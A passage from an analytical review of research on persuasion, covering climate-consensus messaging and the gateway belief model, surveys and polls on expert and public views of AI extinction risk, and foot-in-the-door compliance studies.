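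Većkalov and colleagues did not find that the message increased support for action. Their data fit the hypothesis of no effect about 1.6 times as well as the hypothesis of a small positive effect, which is little evidence either way. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which various kinds of climate messages had no effect on support.

Other research has found similar results. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single consensus message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 SD and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12 SD, with very similar results for climate change and modified food. Effects this small often go undetected in individual studies. When Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus statement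 in a news article, the 1,048 participants revised their estimates of scientific agreement but showed no detectable change in their other climate attitudes.

The 27-country experiment also comes close to testing whether a milder claim can lead people to accept a stronger one. Some participants read only that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis. The shorter message raised belief that climate change is a crisis by 0.06 SD without mentioning a crisis, and the longer message raised it by 0.04 SD, so adding the stronger claim had no measurable benefit. But participants already estimated agreement about the crisis at 84%, close to the actual figure. The comparison would be more informative on a topic where people underestimate expert agreement by more. The researchers had not planned to test whether the shorter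 message affected belief in a crisis, so that result needs repeating.

### Why an indirect effect can mislead

These experiments show that consensus messages change beliefs slightly, but not that they do so by changing perceived consensus. The experiments randomly assigned who read the message, not how far each reader revised their estimate of expert agreement.

Suppose 1,000 people read the 97% message, and half of them trust whoever wrote it. Those who trust the writer raise their estimate of the consensus by 24 points and their belief in climate change by 4 points, while the rest change neither. On average, perceived consensus rises by 12 points and belief by 2. An analyst would find that belief rose by one point for every six points of perceived consensus. The indirect effect would therefore be 12 × 1/6 = 2 points, equal to the total effect. Adding a direct link from the message to belief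 would not change this result, because its estimated size would be zero.

Those numbers would fit the gateway model perfectly, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the trusting readers accepted everything the message said. "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening" states both the scientists' conclusion and how many share it, so a trusting reader could accept the conclusion without paying attention to the percentage. This weakens the researchers' defense of their 2015 model, since finding no direct effect after adjusting for perceived consensus doesn't rule out a common cause.

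Correlational and experimental tests of the gateway model can give different results. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) asked 699 adults in Poland what share of medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe. The answers correlated at 0.69 with the belief that the vaccines worked, and using a statistical model, they found indirect effects of the kind the gateway model predicts. In two further experiments, telling people about the scientific consensus raised perceived consensus but did not detectably change attitudes to vaccines or intentions to get vaccinated.

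Trust in scientists probably explains part of the difference. In the survey, trust correlated at 0.69 with perceived consensus and at 0.72 with belief in the vaccines. Those figures imply that, among people with the same level of trust, perceived consensus and belief would correlate at only about 0.38, and accounting for other shared causes could lower this further. The experiments can't rule out an effect as small as those in the climate studies. But if a one-SD rise in perceived consensus raised belief by 0.69 SD, a message that raised perceived consensus by half an SD would raise belief by about a third of an SD, which experiments of this size would probably detect.

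An earlier American vaccine experiment did find changes in attitudes. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) reported that messages about medical consensus raised perceived agreement by 0.60 SD and support for vaccination by 0.44 SD. Both figures are imprecise because the control group had only 43 people. The effect on support was also almost as large as the effect on perceived agreement, which looks more like direct persuasion than a chain in which effects shrink at each step.

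Researchers can get a better estimate by using only comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If a message affects a belief *only* through perceived consensus, dividing its total effect on the belief by its effect on perceived consensus gives the strength of that link:

b = total effect ÷ effect on perceived consensus

For belief in human causation, the ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.17, in the 2019 experiment and 0.10 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.21, in the 27-country experiment. The ratios for supporting action are about 0.07 and 0.04, respectively. Raising someone's estimate of scientific agreement by one standard deviation would therefore raise their belief in human causation by about a fifth of a standard deviation and their support for action by less than a tenth.

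The calculation assumes that consensus messages persuade people only by changing how much agreement they perceive among scientists. According to Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues in *Learning from and about scientists*, these messages also change what people think of climate scientists. The true link is weaker than these figures suggest if a message also persuades people by making scientists seem more credible, but it could be stronger if the message annoys some readers and makes them less receptive.

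Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in 2019, writing that establishing the later links would take separate experiments that change beliefs and worry independently and then measure support. The link from perceived consensus to belief needs the same kind of test, but it is hard to tell people what scientists have concluded without also telling them the conclusion.

### Which belief comes first

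Another way to look for a gateway is to question the same people more than once and see which belief changes first. In a cross-lagged panel analysis, researchers predict each belief from both beliefs at an earlier time:

later belief = α × earlier belief + β × earlier perceived consensus

They then do the same for later perceived consensus. If β is positive and earlier belief does not help predict later perceived consensus, that looks like evidence for the gateway model. The opposite pattern suggests that people guess what scientists think from their own existing beliefs.

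In 2018, the psychologists John Kerr and Marc Wilson used cross-lagged analysis and found that perceived consensus did not predict later belief in climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied the same year with their own cross-lagged analysis and found that it did. In a separate experiment, *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), Kerr and Wilson found that consensus messages did shift beliefs. They randomly assigned people to read that agreement among scientists was high (97% for climate change) or low (63%), or to read no such message.

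The panel method can't settle the dispute, because it can show an effect where none exists. Suppose perceived consensus and personal belief are both rough measures of one stable attitude to climate science, and neither affects the other. If half of the variation in every answer comes from that attitude and half is random noise, any two answers will correlate at 0.5. β is then (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²), or 0.33. Perceived consensus would seem to have a substantial effect on later belief, and belief an equal effect on later perceived consensus.

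The results can also point in one direction only because people answer one question more consistently than the other. Suppose the stable attitude accounts for 80% of the variation in belief but only 40% of the variation in perceived consensus. Earlier belief would then predict later perceived consensus with a coefficient of 0.50, while earlier perceived consensus would predict later belief with a coefficient of only 0.17, so belief would seem to come first. This may well happen, since most people have probably thought more about whether climate change is real than about the exact percentage of scientists who think so. More elaborate panel models are designed to separate stable differences between people from changes over time, but they still can't rule out that an event, such as a heat wave, changed both beliefs.

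### Skeptics

Some researchers expected consensus messages to make skeptics more skeptical. Kahan argues that people judge evidence partly by whether it fits the views of their political or cultural group, so a conservative told about a climate consensus might dismiss the scientists instead of accepting their conclusion. A few experiments found this effect. Cook and Lewandowsky reported in 2016 that a consensus message backfired among Americans who strongly supported free markets, and Bolsen and Druckman reported something similar among politically sophisticated Republicans.

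Backfiring now looks rare. Cook and Lewandowsky found a backfire effect, but according to van der Linden and colleagues, it did not reappear when Cook and Lewandowsky tested a larger American sample with Ullrich Ecker. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They concluded that consensus messages may provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense pressure from someone, but found no evidence that the messages backfire overall. A conservative may dislike the message and still revise their estimate a little.

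Conservatives often revise their estimates of the scientific consensus more than liberals do. They did so in the 2019 experiment and, less clearly, in the 27-country one, mostly because they started with lower estimates. People with little trust in climate scientists also revised their estimates at least as much as people with more trust. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people find it less threatening to change their view of what scientists think than to change their own views.

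Messages about expert agreement could change perceived consensus without changing personal beliefs very much. In the 2015 data, Kahan found that the message raised perceived consensus by about 28 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats, compared with the control group. It raised belief in human causation by about 3 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats, and worry by about 1 point among Republicans and 5 among Democrats. If perceived consensus were linked equally strongly to personal belief in both parties, Republicans' beliefs should have changed more than four times as much as Democrats'. But these comparisons rest on very few people, and much of the 28-point figure comes from Republicans in the control group, who lowered their consensus estimates by about 10 points for no obvious reason.

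In the much larger 2019 sample of 6,301 people, perceived consensus also changed more among conservatives, with no reliable difference in how much their own beliefs changed. The difference in beliefs predicted by the gateway model here is too small for even a sample of this size to detect. So nobody has shown that the link is weaker among skeptics, but a large change in what skeptics think scientists believe does not by itself show that they have changed their own minds.

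In other countries, the people with the most room to change are not always conservatives. In *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication in China, Zeng and colleagues found that people who reported being less affected by global warming revised their estimates of the consensus more. In Germany, where belief in human-caused climate change is already common, messages about the consensus have raised people's estimates of it without detectably changing their other climate attitudes.

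### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measure beliefs within minutes, but the change in perceived consensus lasts longer. It was still detectable after a week in the Polish vaccine studies, and Većkalov and colleagues cite climate experiments that detected it days or weeks later.

There is less evidence on personal belief, and it is less encouraging. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in which a consensus message immediately raised Americans' estimates of the probability that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, those estimates no longer differed significantly from their levels before the message. The message did not increase support for climate policies at either point.

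Measuring the effect of one message after six months is a weak test of a campaign that repeats the same fact for years. Repetition may slow the fading of the effect, but it probably also has diminishing returns, since people in the 27-country experiment who already knew the 97% figure revised their estimates less. An advocate who hopes to use perceived consensus as a gateway to a stronger claim may have to argue for that claim soon after the consensus message, while the message's small effect on people's own beliefs lasts.

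### False messages about consensus

If perceived consensus is a gateway, false claims that scientists disagree should reduce belief and support. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The gateway (mis)belief model* by reanalyzing two American experiments. The misleading message in the first experiment was a real petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists reject human-caused climate change.

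In that experiment, 207 people saw the 97% message, and a week later about half of them also saw the petition. Those who saw the petition estimated the consensus at 83% on average, compared with 90% among those who did not. Their belief that climate change was happening was 0.2 points lower on a 7-point scale. Worry, support for action and belief in human causation were also lower by similar amounts, but those differences were not statistically significant in such a small sample.

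The other experiment had 755 participants and found clearer effects. Misinformation lowered perceived consensus from 72% to 63% and significantly reduced both beliefs, as well as worry and support for action. Logemann and colleagues also found indirect effects through perceived consensus, but these have the same weakness as before, because a reader who trusts the misinformation may accept several of its claims at once. An earlier paper, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017), found that articles giving contrarian scientists equal space also lowered perceived consensus, but had no statistically significant effect on anything else.

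The larger of Logemann and colleagues' experiments also conflicts with the model's prediction that effects shrink along the chain. Support for action is the last step and is supposed to be reached mainly through worry, yet misinformation explained about 2% of the variation in support and about 1% of the variation in worry. Some of the effect on support probably came by another route. For example, someone who hears that scientists disagree may decide that action can wait without becoming less worried about the climate.

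## Expert warnings and single arguments about AI

Climate campaigners can say that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Famous people have endorsed warnings about AI, but there is no equivalent figure to quote because AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The typical researcher gives a lower probability of extinction than many members of the public do.

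### What AI experts say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures, from a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high estimates.

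Other researchers in the survey estimated the chance that the same outcome would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10%. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers clearly depend on the wording. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023. The organizers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

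O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. In summer 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers. These results are compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misuse they consider almost certain.

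More recent panels have asked about catastrophes short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings, see one another's reasons and can then revise. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts also rated only the risks they specialized in, and people may specialize in a risk because they think it is serious. When all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%. Saeri and colleagues call this "dispersion rather than consensus".

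The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, used a much stricter definition, counting only an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

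An advocate could therefore cite the Delphi survey, in which experts saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities alone. A skeptic could respond with another survey, in which experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%.

### Claims that many experts accept

A consensus message needs a claim that experts either accept or reject, and the share who accept it. Surveys of AI experts offer several such claims, some of them more useful to skeptics.

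| Claim | Share of experts who agree | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Field |
| Society should prioritize AI safety research more | 70% | Grace and colleagues |
| If AI outperforms humans at every task, extremely bad outcomes such as extinction have at least a 5% chance | 58% | Grace and colleagues |
| People's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research | 55% | Grace and colleagues |
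| AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 41–51%, depending on wording | Grace and colleagues |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | Field |
| Existential risk is the most worrying thing about AI | 3% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

The two most popular claims are about what researchers and society should do, and a person can accept both while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. In Field's small survey, 77% of the experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth thought both. An advocate who quoted only the 77% would be accurate, but anyone who knew the 43% figure could easily cite it in reply.

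Consensus messages also depend on trust. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences. People who consider AI scientists reckless may ignore their warnings, or may find them especially convincing because the scientists are admitting that their own work is dangerous. Political ideology also predicts views of AI science much less strongly than views of climate science, so warnings from AI scientists may meet less partisan resistance.

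### Consensus messages about beneficial AI

Communication researchers have applied the gateway belief model to promoting AI rather than warning about it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus raised perceived consensus, which led to more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these beliefs and feelings, the messages increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness.

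The route depended on "collective scientific efficacy", meaning how well people think scientists can work together. Favorable beliefs mattered more when people rated this ability low, and hope mattered more when they rated it high.

The experiments suggest that people will revise their view of what scientists think about AI, just as they do for climate change. But the experiments measured support for beneficial AI research, not belief in risk, so they don't show that hearing about expert worry leads people to accept the core claim. The effects on support are also indirect, with the same weakness as in the climate studies. A message that makes people more hopeful about AI might even make them less willing to believe it could end in catastrophe.

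### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of researchers, has more directly tested expert opinion as an argument for the core claim. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in 2024, with 500 in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

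In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Among 500 people, a gap at least this large between those moving up and those moving down would occur about 7% of the time if both were equally likely, so the arguments may not have raised belief at all. If the public's answers vary about as much as the researchers' did in 2023, when the standard deviation was 23 points, the rise is about 0.06 SD, which is similar to the effect of a consensus message on the belief that climate change is happening.

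One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about AI possibly contributing substantially to music production. It ranked third for being compelling, though participants may have thought it was a good argument about music. Two of the ten real arguments did worse than the placebo at raising risk estimates, so some of the changes in estimates probably came from answering the same question twice. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because they could not find their earlier position again.

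Another 40 people saw counterarguments listed below the argument, and 21 of them lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Whether people saw counterarguments seems to have depended on which poll they took, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. Outside a survey, people usually hear a reply to a warning eventually, so a small rise measured before then may not last.

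The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a rival species or as an agent with its own goals came next, and the argument from expert opinion came last. The stronger effect of the arguments about human processes fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans misusing AI than about autonomous AI agents.

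That ranking is uncertain. With eleven arguments, only about 45 people would have read each one, and at the overall rates, about nine of them would have moved up and seven down. If all eleven arguments had been equally persuasive, expert opinion would still have had a one in eleven chance of ranking last. AI Impacts describes the work as "small and scrappy", without careful analysis or error checking.

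### How quoting experts could lower belief

If the result for expert opinion is real, the argument's wording may explain it. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A reader who commented on the post suggested that people moved their estimates toward this number. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so this would mostly have lowered them.

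Suppose each person moves a tenth of the way from their own probability, p, to the experts' figure, q:

new probability = p + 0.1 × (q − p)

If q is 5%, an estimate of 24% falls to 22.1%, one of 11% falls to 10.4%, and one of 1% rises to 1.4%. If everyone puts the same weight on the experts, the average estimate falls whenever it starts above 5%. In this model, people lower their estimates because they trust experts. Perceived expert opinion would influence personal belief much as the gateway model predicts, but in the opposite direction from the one campaigners want.

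The same commenter doubted that people meant their original answers, since the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction. If the commenter is right, some participants may have used the 5% figure to correct a careless guess without changing their minds.

AI Impacts did not ask participants what they thought experts believed, so the polls can't confirm either explanation. Researchers could test the effect of the number by randomly assigning people to read one of three summaries of the same survey: that experts are worried, that the median expert gives extinction a 5% chance, or that between 41% and 51% of experts give it at least a 10% chance.

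Expert opinion may be more useful for supporting a milder claim. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, compared with 35% for the general public. In the model above, quoting the experts' figure would raise the typical person's estimate by 2.7 percentage points. This may not help with the core claim, since many people can imagine AI causing a disaster on that scale without thinking it could cause extinction.

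### Longer warnings and trusted messengers

Longer warnings appear to have larger effects, although the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event of about an hour where Soares spoke. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average probability they gave to extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

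People who were new to the subject changed most. The average rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard a little about the arguments, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers.

The audience was sympathetic, since 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and there was no control group. Worry rose even in the control group of the 2019 climate experiment, so the real effect of the talk may have been much smaller than 6 points. Kestin, the moderator, raised counterarguments, and estimates still rose. Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, which is one difference from the AI Impacts polls.

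A few other studies report large changes after people read or watched a single item. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. In 2023, *AI X-Risk in the News* reported that median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from *The Economist*, and suggested that trusted outlets have more influence. In a comment on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, someone who had run similar tests wrote that a leading AI professor on a trusted channel seemed to work best. But news items also differ in length and content, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the outlet or the professor.

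The results probably also depend on how researchers measure persuasion. Wilson's wording suggests that readers judged how much their own views had changed, which may produce larger effects than asking for a probability before and after reading. One participant in the AI Impacts polls rated how compelling an argument was as 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In Field's experiment, experts found a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell the most plausible of the passages, but it did not change their beliefs detectably more than the others did.

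To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and randomly vary whose name was on it, for example Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, an unnamed scientist or nobody. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind on extinction risk, and none on open letters such as the 2023 statement.

### When experts disagree in public

People who hear that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried may also hear that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is dismissive. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this disagreement as a sign that AI is still an immature field. It argues that nearly all the Manhattan Project scientists, by contrast, would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe.

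It is worrying if the people building a technology can't agree on whether it is safe, and this is a reasonable argument for caution. But people may conclude that nobody knows and that they can ignore the question for now. In one experiment, false claims of disagreement about climate change lowered support for action. There do not seem to be comparable experiments on AI risk, where the disagreement is real.

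Hearing that experts disagree about extinction risk could raise or lower people's estimates, depending on what they believed before. As an invented example, suppose worried experts put the chance of extinction at 20%, dismissive experts put it at zero, and someone thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. Averaging the two views gives 10%, which would raise the estimate of someone who started at 1% and lower that of someone who started at 24%.

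## Foot-in-the-door studies and what they say about belief

Campaigners can also skip the argument and ask people to do something small, such as signing a petition to protect children from AI chatbots, hoping that signers will be more open to the core claim later. This tactic draws on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who first agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The effect appears in many experiments, but nearly all of them measure what people agree to do rather than what they believe.

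### The two 1966 experiments

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the foot-in-the-door effect in 1966 with two experiments in Palo Alto, California. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of their paper for psychology teachers, describes both experiments.

In the first study, a man phoned women chosen at random from the telephone directory and said he was from the "California Consumers' Group". He asked some of them to answer questions about household soaps, then went through the questions with those who agreed. He made the same request to others but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents. He told a third group about the survey without asking them to do anything. Three days later, all three groups got another call, and a control group got its first. This time the request was to let five or six men into their homes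 for two hours to count and classify their household products.

| First call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, followed by the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey, but no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Each group had about 36 women, so the 31-point gap between the top and bottom rows could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points. The 11-point advantage of agreeing without answering any questions could easily be due to chance.

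About a third of the women asked to answer survey questions refused, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser rightly kept them in the figures. About 79% of the women who answered the questions agreed to the visit, but comparing that with 22% in the control group would exaggerate the effect, because the control group includes women who would have refused the survey. If those women would also have refused the visit, about 33% of the rest of the control group agreed to it, and the fair comparison is 79% with 33%. A campaign makes the same mistake when it compares the views of its petition signers with those of the general public.

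In the second experiment, researchers first made one of four small requests. They asked residents to put a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window, put up a similar sign reading "Keep California Beautiful", or sign a petition to California's senators on one of those two topics. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request, if any, each resident had received, asked residents to accept a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yards for at least a week. Of the residents first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. About 47% agreed in the other three groups, compared with fewer than 20% in a control group that had received no earlier request.

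The petition about keeping California beautiful differed from the final request in topic, task and the person asking, yet it more than doubled agreement. Signing it gives nobody a reason to think dangerous driving is a bigger problem. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people had come to see themselves as the kind of person who does this sort of thing. The safe-driving petition did no better than the one about beauty, so sharing a topic with the final request made no visible difference unless the task was similar too.

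With only 112 people in five groups, though, a real difference of 20 points between the two petitions could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also assigned whole blocks to each group. Because neighbors tend to be alike, the results are less precise than the number of participants suggests.

### Why a small yes might lead to a bigger one

Freedman and Fraser's suggestion fits the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as an outside observer would. Someone who signs a petition may conclude that they are a helpful person, or that they care about the issue. If the theory is right, the effect should be stronger when the first act takes more effort, and weaker when the person has another reason for acting, such as payment.

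It also predicts that refusing the first request should make people less helpful. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham phoned some people with a request to answer 8 questions, which almost anyone would accept, and others with a request to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organization then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. In the group with the small first request, 52% agreed, compared with 22% in the group with the large one and 33% among people who had received no earlier request. With about 30 people in each of the first two groups, the 30-point gap between them is unlikely to be chance, but neither group differs clearly from the control group. (In the door-in-the-face technique, by contrast, refusing a large request makes people more likely to accept a smaller one.)

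Burger and Caldwell tested the prediction about payment in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (2003). People who received $1 for signing a petition about homelessness rated themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did. Two days later, they were also less likely to volunteer for a food drive. People who were told that they were helpful rated themselves as more altruistic and were more likely to volunteer.

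A second explanation is commitment. People who have taken a position may feel uncomfortable contradicting it, especially in front of others. If so, the technique should work only when both requests concern the same issue, since a person can support safe driving and ignore litter without contradiction. Seligman, Miller and colleagues (1976) made this prediction in *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, but the similarity of the issues did not matter. A person could also feel committed to being helpful in general, which would explain the result but is hard to distinguish from self-perception.

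In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked some students to sign a letter to the president encouraging aid for the homeless. A few days later, a caller asked them to help with a food drive. Signing the letter made students who had a clear sense of who they were more likely to help. This result fits either explanation, since such people may be quicker to draw conclusions about themselves from an act, or may care more about acting consistently.

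Reactance, or resistance to pressure, works against both processes. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second, larger request and when. Participants agreed more often than people who heard only the large request if a different person asked or if the same person waited two days, but not if the same person asked again immediately. Someone who has just done a stranger a favor may reasonably feel that the stranger is now taking advantage.

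In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that several of these processes operate at once, which would explain why the same technique can succeed, fail or backfire. The effect is most likely when people carry out a fairly demanding first request and see themselves as helpful for doing so. It weakens or reverses when they are paid, when they refuse the first request, or when the same person immediately asks for more. This account fits the evidence well, but it could also fit almost any result, since a researcher can attribute a success to self-perception and a failure to reactance.

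### How large the effect is

Researchers can convert a difference between two percentages into standard deviations with the formula

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

where the odds ratio compares the odds of agreeing in the two groups. Freedman and Fraser's first experiment gives an effect of about 0.75 SD, and the largest gap in the second gives at least 1.4 SD. These are enormous effects for a phone call or a three-inch sign.

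Later studies have found a much smaller effect. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 37 results from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, such as donating or volunteering, and found an average effect of 0.44 SD (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). An effect of this size would raise agreement from 22%, the rate in Freedman and Fraser's first control group, to about 39%, compared with the 53% that Freedman and Fraser found.

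The true effect also varies a lot around the average. Ferguson and colleagues estimated its standard deviation across studies at 0.35. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one study in ten has a true effect in the wrong direction, even before accounting for chance variation.

The 0.44 estimate may be too high for campaigns. Half of the results came from samples of 74 people or fewer, and the unpublished data that Ferguson and colleagues obtained included no foot-in-the-door studies. They ran a statistical check for missing results and found no sign of any, but such checks are not very sensitive with 37 mostly small studies. They also included only studies that measured the second behavior in the same session as the first. Freedman and Fraser's experiments, with gaps of three days and two weeks, would not have qualified. The estimate is therefore little evidence of how someone who signs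 a petition in March will respond to another request in April.

A direct replication suggests that the effect also depends on time and place. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, the small request increased agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country. They add that nobody has since found an effect as large as the original.

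The home visit may have become a poor test of the technique. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski found that compliance fell over time, and Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman today would let five or six strange men search through her home because of a phone call. When few people in any group agree, an experiment has little chance of detecting a difference between groups. A request to sign a second petition is much more ordinary, so the failed replications don't show that the technique would fail with petitions.

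### Good deeds that excuse bad ones

Self-perception theory seems to imply that any good deed should lead to more good deeds, whether or not someone asked for it. Research on moral licensing instead predicts that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. In the best-known example, Monin and Miller (2001), participants who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements later gave more discriminatory answers in a hypothetical hiring task than comparison groups did.

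Ferguson and colleagues tested both ideas across 217 results from experiments that had people do, remember or imagine a good deed. The direction of the effect depended on the type of study:

| Type of study | Number of results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door, later good behavior | 37 | 0.44 SD toward consistency |
| Other studies, later good behavior | 109 | 0.03 SD toward licensing, about zero |
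| Other studies, later bad behavior | 67 | 0.25 SD toward licensing |

The licensing result is fragile. After one correction for unpublished studies, the effect on bad behavior was −0.04 SD, essentially zero, although the range of plausible values was wide. A large replication of Monin and Miller's experiment found an effect of 0.15 SD, compared with 0.87 SD in the original. Two earlier meta-analyses estimated the licensing effect at about 0.3 SD, but they included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing.

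The near-zero effect in the middle row is more relevant to petitions, because later attending a meeting or signing something else is also a good deed. It gives no reason to worry that signers will generally feel they have done their part. It also counts against self-perception theory, since people who remember or perform a good deed outside a foot-in-the-door study should also come to see themselves as helpful.

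The effect may come from responding to one request and then facing a larger one, for example because refusing feels more awkward after saying yes. The foot-in-the-door studies also tend to be older and smaller, so differences in research quality could explain some of the contrast. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that existing theories cannot readily explain the overall pattern.

### Whether a small act changes what people believe

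People can agree to a request without accepting a claim. A homeowner may put up a safe-driving sign because saying no to a polite stranger is awkward, without thinking the roads have become more dangerous. Agreement to the request could rise from 20% to 76% without anyone changing their beliefs about driving.

James Dillard looked for a change in attitudes in a field experiment, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990). He varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. Neither affected their attitudes or whether they accepted the second request. Dillard concluded that people may still infer something about themselves from the first request, but not in the way self-perception theory describes. His result also conflicts with Burger's conclusion that demanding first requests work better. Freedman and Fraser found that 53% of people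 who answered questions accepted the second request, against 33% of those who only agreed to answer them, but they studied so few people that the gap could be chance.

Burger and Caldwell did find a change in how altruistic people thought they were, and their statistical analysis suggested that this change explained the later volunteering. But while seeing oneself as altruistic is a reason to help at a food drive, it isn't a reason to revise one's estimate of how many people are homeless or how likely AI is to cause extinction. Like most analyses of indirect effects, theirs also can't rule out that the dollar lowered self-rated altruism and volunteering by separate routes, for example by making the petition seem like a business transaction.

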